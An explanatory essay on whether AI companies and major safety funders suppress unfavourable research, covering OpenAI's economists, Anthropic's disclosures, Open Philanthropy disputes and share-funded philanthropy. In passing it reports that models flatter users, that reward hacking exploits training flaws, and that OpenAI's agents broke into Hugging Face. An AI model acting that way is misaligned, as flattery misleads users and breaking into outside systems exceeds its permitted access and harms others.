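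Coefficient Giving opened a broader competition, *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations and promises "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The competition's front page doesn't mention pacing, though someone who wanted to build a system for auditing computing power could reasonably apply.

Coefficient's decisions on such applications could help test Elmore's allegation. By July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for tools to slow AI, but he still rejects a halt. If Coefficient now funds work on pacing, that alone will be weak evidence, because pacing has also become more politically realistic. A better test would be how Coefficient treats two proposals for the same chip inspection method, one meant to enforce a speed limit and the other a complete halt. Their technical merits would be almost identical, so if Coefficient funded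 only the first, it would need to explain what reason it had besides their purpose.

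## What companies study and publish about the effects of their own products

OpenAI holds the records of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it can avoid finding out how ChatGPT affects them by doing nothing. That decision leaves no rejected applicant who could complain in public, as there is when Coefficient turns down a proposal for research on a pause.

An economist who wants to know whether ChatGPT steers young women toward lower-paid careers than it does young men could ask it for career advice thousands of times. That would show only what it answers, not what people do with the answers. OpenAI could study real conversations, and it could also give a random half of its users a version that handles career questions differently, then survey both groups a year later. The question is unwelcome to OpenAI because a finding of harm might lead to lawsuits or new regulation.

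### Counting papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI Disclosures Project, tried to measure how much research companies publish on the risks of AI in everyday use. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation paid for the study, and no developer funded it. The project campaigns for disclosure, however, so it had its own reason to welcome the result.

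The researchers sorted the papers in four steps:

1. They kept papers with words such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract, which removed about half.
2. A language model checked whether the remaining papers were really about safety or reliability, and 1,178 passed.
3. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of eight categories. These included alignment, testing, ethics and bias, and risks after deployment, meaning after people start using a product.
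4. In a separate search of all the generative AI papers, the researchers looked for keywords on eight high-risk subjects.

They also split the credit for joint papers, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Most of the companies' safety papers were about alignment and testing, and most of that work concerned models before release. The researchers had two language models examine the testing papers and found that only about 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with models in use. The eight high-risk subjects made up 4 percent of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The last column of the table shows how many papers the companies would have published on each subject if they had given it the same share of their output as the universities did.

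| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
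| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The companies published far fewer papers than expected on medicine, misinformation and finance, and twice as many as expected on accuracy, which customers will pay for. They were only about one paper short on behaviour, because universities hardly studied it either. A finding that chatbots are addictive could seriously damage a company. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots, although the chatbot company Character.AI already faced lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to its bots.

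Strauss and colleagues argue that universities wrote so little on these subjects because they lacked data. Self-interest can't explain it, since universities have no chatbots to protect. If the lack of data is the reason, companies should be held to a higher standard than universities, because they have the data and could be expected to publish more.

The counts are also rough. A paper on whether chatbots make people lonely would not count under behaviour unless its title or abstract used a word like "addictive" or "persuasive". A paper on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training, would count even if it did not concern users. The study excluded system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, and these often describe tests of persuasion. It also seems to have missed the full InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, one of the most cited papers in the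 field.

Better search keywords would fix some of the problems with counting publications, but a count can't show whether a company never looked for harm or found it and didn't disclose it. Someone inside the company would have to provide that information.

### OpenAI's economists

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had included a group of economic researchers (Fortune, 2024). The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company and wrote that people reviewed OpenAI's output "from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him.

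By late 2025, OpenAI's economists worked under its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. He reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former political adviser to Bill Clinton, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarises a December 2025 WIRED investigation. Lehane was therefore responsible for both OpenAI's political reputation and the research most likely to hurt it.

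Four sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable economic findings. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left. DigiconAsia's *Economist's real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) adds that the team had scaled back its studies of which jobs were vulnerable to AI.

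OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to the WIRED headline reproduced in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Cunningham now works at METR. His METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, mentions a study he co-wrote at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, so he had been able to publish some research at the company.

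In April 2026 the New York Times published a more specific account by the journalist Jasmine Sun. According to Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Lehane and his staff "appeared to deprioritize" work that could produce unflattering results. Her sources named five subjects:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between cities and the countryside
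- ChatGPT's influence on users' career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

An employee who had worked with Lehane told Sun that whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative aspect of AI, Lehane said the company would not "release something about a problem until we have a solution for it". Lehane told her that he wanted economists who informed policy rather than pursuing "niche" academic questions. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said.

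Lehane's explanation fits some of these subjects better than others. Long-run forecasts about such a new technology are speculative, and a company could reasonably decide they aren't worth the effort. But the gap between men and women, or between cities and the countryside, is a simple fact that a government planning a training programme could use immediately.

The employee's account has some support. In the forum post *On closed-door AI safety research*, which is based partly on conversations with current and former staff, a former OpenAI policy researcher likewise said it was much harder to publish on a problem without also offering a solution. Sun interviewed more than 50 people over two and a half months, according to her *notes on AI, labor, and China* on jasmi.news. However, the key witnesses are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one writer.

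Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, goes further than Sun by describing the five projects as "killed studies". Sun reported only that OpenAI seemed to give them low priority. None of these accounts identifies a finished study whose result OpenAI knew before it decided not to publish.

### What OpenAI published afterwards

In an October 2025 policy paper, published two months before WIRED's report, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to be "first to truth" about AI's impacts and that some jobs would disappear (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026 it published a study of the kind it had reportedly scaled back. *The AI jobs transition framework* estimates that 18 percent of American jobs face a relatively high risk of automation in the short term. The accompanying announcement, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), says the analysis covers 148 million jobs, so about 27 million face this risk.

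OpenAI also found from its own usage data that AI could in theory handle 90 percent of the tasks in the highest-risk occupations, but that workers used it for less than a quarter of that. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) treated the report as relatively reassuring.

The report shows that OpenAI publishes some unwelcome numbers, but it doesn't refute the employee's account of Lehane's rule. In the same month, OpenAI had released policy proposals that included a 32-hour working week and a public fund to give citizens a stake in AI companies. This timing is consistent with OpenAI withholding problems until it had solutions, but also with its economists needing until April to finish the report.

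In October 2026 OpenAI released publicly downloadable data on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work (OpenAI, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026). Researchers can compare countries, follow changes over time and match the figures to other economic statistics. But they can't tell from these totals what happened to an individual user, so the economist studying career advice would still lack the necessary data.

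The following month, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork published research on demand for freelancers. The announcement of this research, part of OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, emphasises new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. In June, UCLA researchers Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang had reached a gloomier conclusion about the same marketplace. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they followed 49,610 freelancers through more than two million contracts between 2021 and March 2026. They found that demand for the work most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became better predictors.

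Both findings can be true, because clients may spend more on AI projects while looking for the cheapest person to write a product description. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's announcement would miss the fall in demand found by the UCLA researchers, who could study it without OpenAI's help because the contracts were made on Upwork. Nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable record of what people confide to ChatGPT. None of OpenAI's publications described here examines ChatGPT's environmental impact or its influence on career decisions, two of the subjects on Sun's list.

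### Unfavourable findings from Anthropic

Sun thought that Anthropic's researchers seemed less afraid than OpenAI's to publish bad news. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a small but growing fraction of Claude users were letting Claude make their most personal and consequential decisions, and often regretted it later. In one of Anthropic's experiments, junior engineers who relied on AI to write code didn't finish much faster and understood their work less well afterwards.

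Anthropic also studied flattery, in a paper that Strauss and colleagues include in their sample. The findings reflect poorly on preference-based training. The researchers found that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, probably because people sometimes prefer a persuasive, agreeable answer to a correct one.

These papers are better evidence of openness than Amodei's frequent warnings that AI may eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by 2030. An investor who hears that warning may conclude that Claude will be able to do those jobs, whereas no customer is more likely to buy Claude after reading that engineers who rely on AI learn less. Saunders points out, though, that Anthropic has built its brand partly on publishing bad results, so even an embarrassing paper can help the company somewhat.

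Outsiders have used Anthropic's published usage data to reach unfavourable conclusions. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, drew on the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people do with Claude. It compared changes in pay before and after ChatGPT's launch between occupations where people used Claude heavily and other occupations. It found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change.

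AI may not be the only reason low-paid workers lost ground after 2023. Labour shortages had pushed up their wages unusually fast after the pandemic, so they might have lost ground anyway. Still, Anthropic had released data that another company could use to argue that AI was holding down pay.

Anthropic's openness has limits. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, its privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people using the Claude app but not businesses that build Claude into their own products. Those businesses could include a hospital or an employer screening job applicants, whose patients and applicants may not know they are dealing with Claude. A company that is open about its users may also withhold information about its internal research, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast that research was accelerating.

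### Ordinary reasons for silence

*On closed-door AI safety research* states with confidence that frontier developers keep some safety research internal, but explains why much more tentatively. Most of the reasons may be mundane: writing a good paper takes time that a team could spend on the next model, and many useful improvements seem too small for a paper. Developers may also hold back results that criminals could misuse and early findings that could cause a false alarm.

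The post also describes less innocent motives. A developer may want to remain the only developer customers consider safe. It may have found a safeguard that works but costs too much, and publishing the finding would lead people to ask why the developer isn't using it. Or it may not want to draw attention to a problem it can't solve.

Insiders at OpenAI have had different experiences. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao said most of its research on catastrophic risks does get published, but warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met such pushback on several projects. These accounts could all be true if the obstacles depend on the subject and on how stubborn the researcher is.

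Many of the good reasons for secrecy apply poorly to research on a product's effects. Knowing how many women use ChatGPT would not help a hacker or a rival trying to train a better model. Privacy is a serious concern, since people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, but it need not stop OpenAI from publishing totals. For the September 2026 edition of *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI had ChatGPT sort messages from business customers by task, without any person reading them, and reported that 16.8 percent of work-related messages concerned tasks associated with an occupation other than the sender's.

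Commercial secrecy is harder to dismiss as a reason not to publish, because competitors can use detailed usage figures to decide which customers to pursue. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than OpenAI's. One embargo can serve both commercial secrecy and the company's reputation. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Publications also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no such policy, so the embargo may not explain the whole drop.

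Self-driving car companies have similar motives. In interviews for a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in that industry said companies kept crash data to themselves because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Regulators can demand some of that data after a crash, but bad career advice from a chatbot leaves no physical evidence to investigate.

### Telling delay from suppression

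Lehane's reported rule resembles a respectable practice in computer security, but differs in two ways. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser usually tells its maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing, because criminals could exploit the flaw in the meantime. Nobody can exploit a gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT. The researcher also normally sets a deadline, without which a company can hide a problem for as long as it remains unsolved.

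Such a rule distorts the public record even if every published paper is accurate. If OpenAI completed 20 studies and half found harm, it might publish all ten that found no harm and only the two that found harm it could remedy. Readers would then see harm in 2 of 12 studies, or 17 percent, instead of 50 percent.

The clearest evidence of suppression would be a finished study that a company approved for publication in principle and then withheld once its managers saw the result. A privacy lawyer's objection was probably sincere if it came before anyone analysed the data, but probably a pretext if it first came up a week after the researchers found that heavy users were becoming more isolated and nobody had raised it about a favourable study of the same conversations. It would also help to know whether the reviewer who stopped the paper worked in security or in public relations.

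Drug companies used to publish favourable trials and withhold others, so regulators and journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them. AI developers could similarly register each study of their products' effects before looking at the data, and later give a reason for any study they didn't publish. An evaluator with access like METR's could check the register against internal records.

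A register wouldn't reveal questions that a company had decided never to ask, so outsiders would need the company's data to study them. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples, letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allowing regulators to demand whatever they need. In return, companies would get some protection from lawsuits over what they disclosed. This might encourage them to cooperate, but it could also make it harder for injured users to get compensation.

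The proposal borrows from banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them when they do so in good faith. But those reports are secret, and a bank may not even reveal that it has filed one. If AI companies' reports were also secret, regulators would learn how chatbots affect people, but users would not.

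## Criticism of the main funders

Researchers may lose access to an AI company's data if they criticise the company, but if they criticise a funder they may lose their income, and in AI safety they may find no other funder of similar size. People in the field have argued for years about whether researchers are right to fear this.

### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying threats to humanity's survival were not yet adequate and might even increase the danger. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the most influential in the field, and argued that it mixes its supporters' moral values into seemingly neutral risk analysis.

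Cremer recounted in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) that her paper with Kemp went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the authors chose because they expected scepticism. Some people, many of them senior scholars, tried to prevent publication and told the authors privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut people off from funders such as Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. Others thanked them privately for the paper but would not have dared to write it.

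Several funders replied under her post. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, wrote that the account pained him and offered to help find money for critical work. The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, also wanted to fund critiques. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy was glad the authors had published, and said that whoever had warned them did not speak for it.

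Nothing in the exchange suggests that a funder had threatened Cremer and Kemp. But senior people had tried to stop a paper because of what they guessed donors would think, which can happen without any donor knowing. A public assurance from a funder helps only if those people believe it, and a funder that planned to punish critics would not say so.

Some readers thought the paper deserved harsh criticism. One commenter found it poorly argued because it covered too much and often gave a citation or two where it needed an argument. The commenter thought funders may fairly stop funding people who keep making bad arguments. Another replied that a funder can't easily judge the quality of an argument separately from whether the funder agrees with its conclusion. Cremer had made the related complaint that reviewers demanded far more evidence for democracy than the field had ever demanded for differential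 technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

A funder could test itself for this bias by giving two groups of reviewers versions of a study that differ only in whether the conclusion supports or contradicts the funder's views, then comparing the scores.

In a later argument on the same forum, a defender of effective altruism asked which other critics had suffered serious consequences. The critics answered that fear kept people from publishing, so there would be few examples. That may be true, but it means a shortage of examples can never count against the charge. Decisions that a funder has explained in public are better evidence.

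### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In 2024 Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, announced that it would leave a few areas and would not, by default, enter new ones in the near term. It said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, which would be less than about $19 million based on the $377 million it paid out in the year to June 2024. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

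The announcement did not list the areas, but people familiar with the decision named wild animal welfare, the welfare of shrimp and other invertebrates, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally). Good Ventures also pulled back from the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear reasoning whose members produced much early work on AI risk.

Moskovitz explained the decision in comments under the announcement. He said unusual grants used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as his money, because he had to defend them. He thought research on digital minds encouraged the idea that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He also wrote that he generally considered the areas valuable and hoped other donors would fund them. He later took back part of that comment, saying readers had misunderstood it.

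Moskovitz himself said that something besides merit had influenced the decision, which is unusually direct evidence of cause. However, he cited his own time and reputation, and no AI company would lose money from a study of shrimp. He gave no sign of being influenced by the money a company might lose if researchers concluded that its models could suffer. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

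### Habryka's charge

Oliver Habryka thought the announcement misdescribed the change. He said Good Ventures had ruled out funding for loosely defined communities and associations as well as certain subjects, so an organisation with the wrong associations could lose funding for all its projects, however good they were.

Habryka believed that concern for reputation now determined much of what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his view, a group that wanted its long-term support had to avoid controversial statements and people Moskovitz disliked. He thought nobody would state this rule, because admitting to it would look bad, and that the group would instead receive less and less money until it understood.

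He thought grantees could safely criticise OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy's relationship with it had broken down after OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He thought criticising Anthropic was slightly risky, especially for someone who told the company to stop, but that mixing praise and criticism was fine. He was more worried about criticism of Good Ventures and Moskovitz, because he thought they could decide whether a recommendation from Open Philanthropy became a grant.

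Habryka called his account speculative, though he was confident about the general trend. He also had a grievance against Open Philanthropy, which had cut most of its support for his organisation, Lightcone. Some of his examples were weak. For example, he listed Joe Carlsmith, who was on Open Philanthropy's staff at the time, among the influential thinkers who could no longer get money for the work they considered most important.

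Moskovitz objected that "PR risk" was too narrow an explanation. But because he trusted Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, he accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Moskovitz is now one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons. If Habryka's organisation runs it, as the name suggests, harsh public criticism did not permanently cut Habryka off from Moskovitz's money.

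### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI policy grants, answered a wider set of complaints in late 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, so people could not infer the reason from a refusal, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often his colleagues liked a project but thought another organisation should fund it, or had other priorities that quarter. He added that a grant did not imply agreement, since Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

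He thought AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and he wanted people to criticise reckless behaviour and protect whistleblowers. Several grantees regularly criticised the companies in official statements, and so did many grantees' senior employees, but he thought this happened "too infrequently". Grantees also regularly proposed regulation that nearly all frontier developers seemed to oppose. He later posted examples that a colleague had collected, and corrected the list when Habryka pointed out that it included journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

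Muehlhauser also argued that other donors could fund work that Good Ventures would not. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 of them. Within the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organisations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. These donors declined most recommendations, but the organisations often found funding eventually. Some organisations were better off without Good Ventures, for instance because they wanted a funder with no connection to AI companies. He considered Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders he advised.

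His post did not say whether Good Ventures would support right-of-centre policy groups. When a reader asked, he confirmed that Good Ventures had ruled out some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though he thought critics exaggerated how many.

Muehlhauser's examples are good evidence that grantees don't have to be polite about AI companies. They are much weaker evidence against Habryka's charge about criticising Good Ventures, since a donor can welcome criticism of OpenAI and still resent being criticised himself.

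### What would settle the factual disputes

The two men also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team.

Part of the dispute is about which money to count. Habryka estimated Good Ventures' grants on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million a year, and wanted to exclude any money that other donors would have given anyway. If other donors gave $60 million to organisations that Open Philanthropy had recommended, Good Ventures' share would be 91 percent. If they would have given half of that without the advice, only $30 million would count under his approach, and the share would rise to 95 percent. Muehlhauser's "tens of millions" is compatible with either amount. Habryka also accepted that the share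 could be substantially lower in AI policy, which he knew less about.

Open Philanthropy could settle this by publishing its 2024 recommendations, with amounts and donors, and asking the donors what they would have done without its advice. A breakdown by subject would be more useful than the total, which includes large grants for global health. Someone who wants to study Anthropic needs to know how many funders would consider that project.

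Another disagreement was about right-of-centre AI policy. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but that funders had found few good opportunities in years of searching. Habryka thought people had learned not to propose such projects. If right-of-centre applications rose much faster than other AI policy applications in the months after the October 2025 change, some people had probably been holding back. Republicans' growing interest in AI could also explain a rise, so it would help to ask the new applicants why they had not applied before.

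They also remembered earlier practice differently. Habryka said that until late 2023, staff had told him Open Philanthropy would hardly ever reject a grant that most of them considered much better than average. Muehlhauser replied that staff often disagreed and had never decided by majority vote. Comparing staff ratings with final decisions before and after the 2024 withdrawals would show whether proposals staff rated highly had become more likely to be rejected.

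### One funder or several

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. Researchers with only one possible funder have little power to bargain over what they study, much like workers bargaining over wages in a town with one employer. One adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. He would rather see a second Coefficient than one twice as large, though new foundations might hire him.

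A second large funder could support good projects that Coefficient had misjudged or found too embarrassing to fund. If Coefficient collapsed, as the FTX Foundation did in 2022 after its founder's cryptocurrency company failed, the second funder could keep grantees going. It could also pay for an investigation of Coefficient, which a grantee that depends on Coefficient's money might hesitate to propose.

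If each funder has a 60 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, a project with only one potential funder goes unfunded 60 percent of the time. With five funders who judge independently, it goes unfunded about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵).

The same arithmetic applies to bad projects. If each of five funders independently has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly backing a dangerous project, the chance that at least one will back it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several independent actors decides for all of them. In AI safety, a dangerous project might develop a new training method that makes models much more capable.

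Funders could reduce this danger by sharing information and agreeing not to act against the majority, but a strict agreement would restore much of the single buyer's power. A better compromise would let the majority veto only projects that could cause serious harm, leaving each funder free to support a critical report on the others.

New funders would also bring more ordinary problems. They would compete for a small number of experienced grantmakers, make more mistakes at first, and sometimes fund the same project twice without realising it.

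Funders might also think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a tight circle of funders and researchers who often live, work and socialise together. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributing the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to Anthropic's leadership and "associated grantmakers". Five funders drawn from this circle would make less independent judgments than the calculation assumes. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so the article is a small point in Coefficient's favour.

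Good Ventures and Coefficient largely accept the case for more funders. Moskovitz told Habryka that having Good Ventures as the sole funder caused a variety of problems. Coefficient tells outside donors that it can usually recommend AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. If so, strong projects are missing out on Good Ventures' money for reasons other than merit. Pollard reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that he did not expect the organization to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming expansion of philanthropy.

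### Criticism that funders have paid for

Funders have also paid people to disagree with them. In 2022 a contest run by people in effective altruism offered $100,000 for criticism of the movement. Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 in 2023 for essays on when very capable AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller than many people in the field believed, and a funder that wanted only reassurance about its priorities would not have rewarded them.

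Such contests are limited, though, because the funder picks the question and the judges. An essay on the probability of catastrophe challenges the reasons for a funder's AI grants, but it doesn't examine who gets the grants or what the donors own. A prize can reward finished work, but an investigation of conflicts of interest might need money up front to pay two people for a year and hire a lawyer.

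Coefficient has made a larger commitment to Redwood Research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The grant is larger than all of Coefficient's earlier support for Redwood combined. It helped Redwood examine a serious failure at a frontier developer when OpenAI brought it in as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

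It is weaker evidence that Coefficient would fund equally probing work on Anthropic, because OpenAI invited the investigators and Coefficient's closest ties are to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A harder test would be a proposal from a group that Anthropic had not invited, such as a proposal to interview former employees about the check on computing power that the company cancelled. If Coefficient funded that work and let the group publish whatever it found, the charge that Coefficient protects Anthropic would be much weaker.

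### Money from company shares

Good Ventures may not remain the dominant funder, but many of the donors who could change that have an even more direct interest in AI companies. Stan reports that Berger projects AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations.

Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share. The table values its main sources of charitable money at that price, using figures from *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026).

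| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has not said who will oversee the fund | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66 billion | Mainly the employees, often through donor-advised funds | Most of it from spring 2027 |
| Seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each co-founder | Sales restricted for up to a year, with some earlier release |

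These amounts are potential gifts to all causes, and AI safety may receive only a small part. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, but the promises are not legally binding. As Canelakes explains, money in a donor-advised fund can also stay there indefinitely, because these funds have no annual payout requirement.

This money ties charity closely to Anthropic's success. The three sources total about $248 billion, so by a rough calculation, a 1 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce them by about $2.5 billion, more than the $1.8 billion that all the main AI safety funders together expect to grant in 2026. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations.

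Pollard, citing a spokesperson quoted by the New York Times, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls the shares or whose grants the shares will fund.

### Who will choose the grants

The Public Benefit Fund is the least independent of the new sources. Anthropic owns it outright through a type of company that can give money in several ways. The fund started with 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, and the company's board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has promised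 more details in the coming months.

The people who control Anthropic could therefore control the fund, unless the fund's rules prevent this. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

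Giving away shares would not greatly reduce the founders' influence over Anthropic. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder can donate 98 percent of their shares and still help direct that controlling vote. Such a founder would remain partly responsible for a company that grantees might want to study.

The fund may also do little for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company does safety research internally because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It suggests that the fund might make large gifts to traditional nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, for example to help workers harmed by AI. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That would exclude lobbying for or against a pause, but would still allow research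 on how to enforce one.

Anthropic's employees are the best hope for a wider range of funding decisions. About half of the staff take part in the company's giving programme, and the company adds three shares for every share its longer-serving employees pledge. Two thousand people with different views could support projects that a large foundation would find too strange or too small. But they have all worked for the same company, and many will probably ask the same few advisers where to give.

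When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint its directors. Nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so anyone asking the foundation to pay for a critical study of OpenAI would in effect be asking the company's directors.

### Questions the new donors may dislike

Donors who hold Anthropic shares would have the most to lose from research that supported stopping Anthropic but not its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the company's stock market filing to mean that its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if this plan fails. These donors could therefore dislike a study of whether Anthropic should stop automating its own research.

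The OpenAI Foundation has more to fear from research on ChatGPT's users or on why OpenAI failed to contain its agents. It might also prefer not to fund a study of whether a charity should control an AI company. Employees of either company may dislike evidence that their work made the world less safe, even after they have sold all their shares.

None of this proves that they would refuse. Jaan Tallinn's fund supported pause campaigners despite his stake in Anthropic. But that depended on his willingness to fund people who might reduce his wealth, and the new donors could make such independence rely less on character. They could sell donated shares on a fixed schedule, so that the charity's budget did not rise and fall with one company. They could also permanently give part of the money to grantmakers who own no shares in any AI company and do not need the donors' approval.

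Anthropic could apply this to the Public Benefit Fund before the fund makes its first grant. If the company's directors can block a grant or replace the people who approved it, an applicant who wants to investigate Anthropic will have good reason to seek funding elsewhere. The fund could reduce that deterrent by reserving some money for research on frontier developers, including Anthropic, and by publishing a reason whenever it rejects a proposal that independent reviewers recommended.
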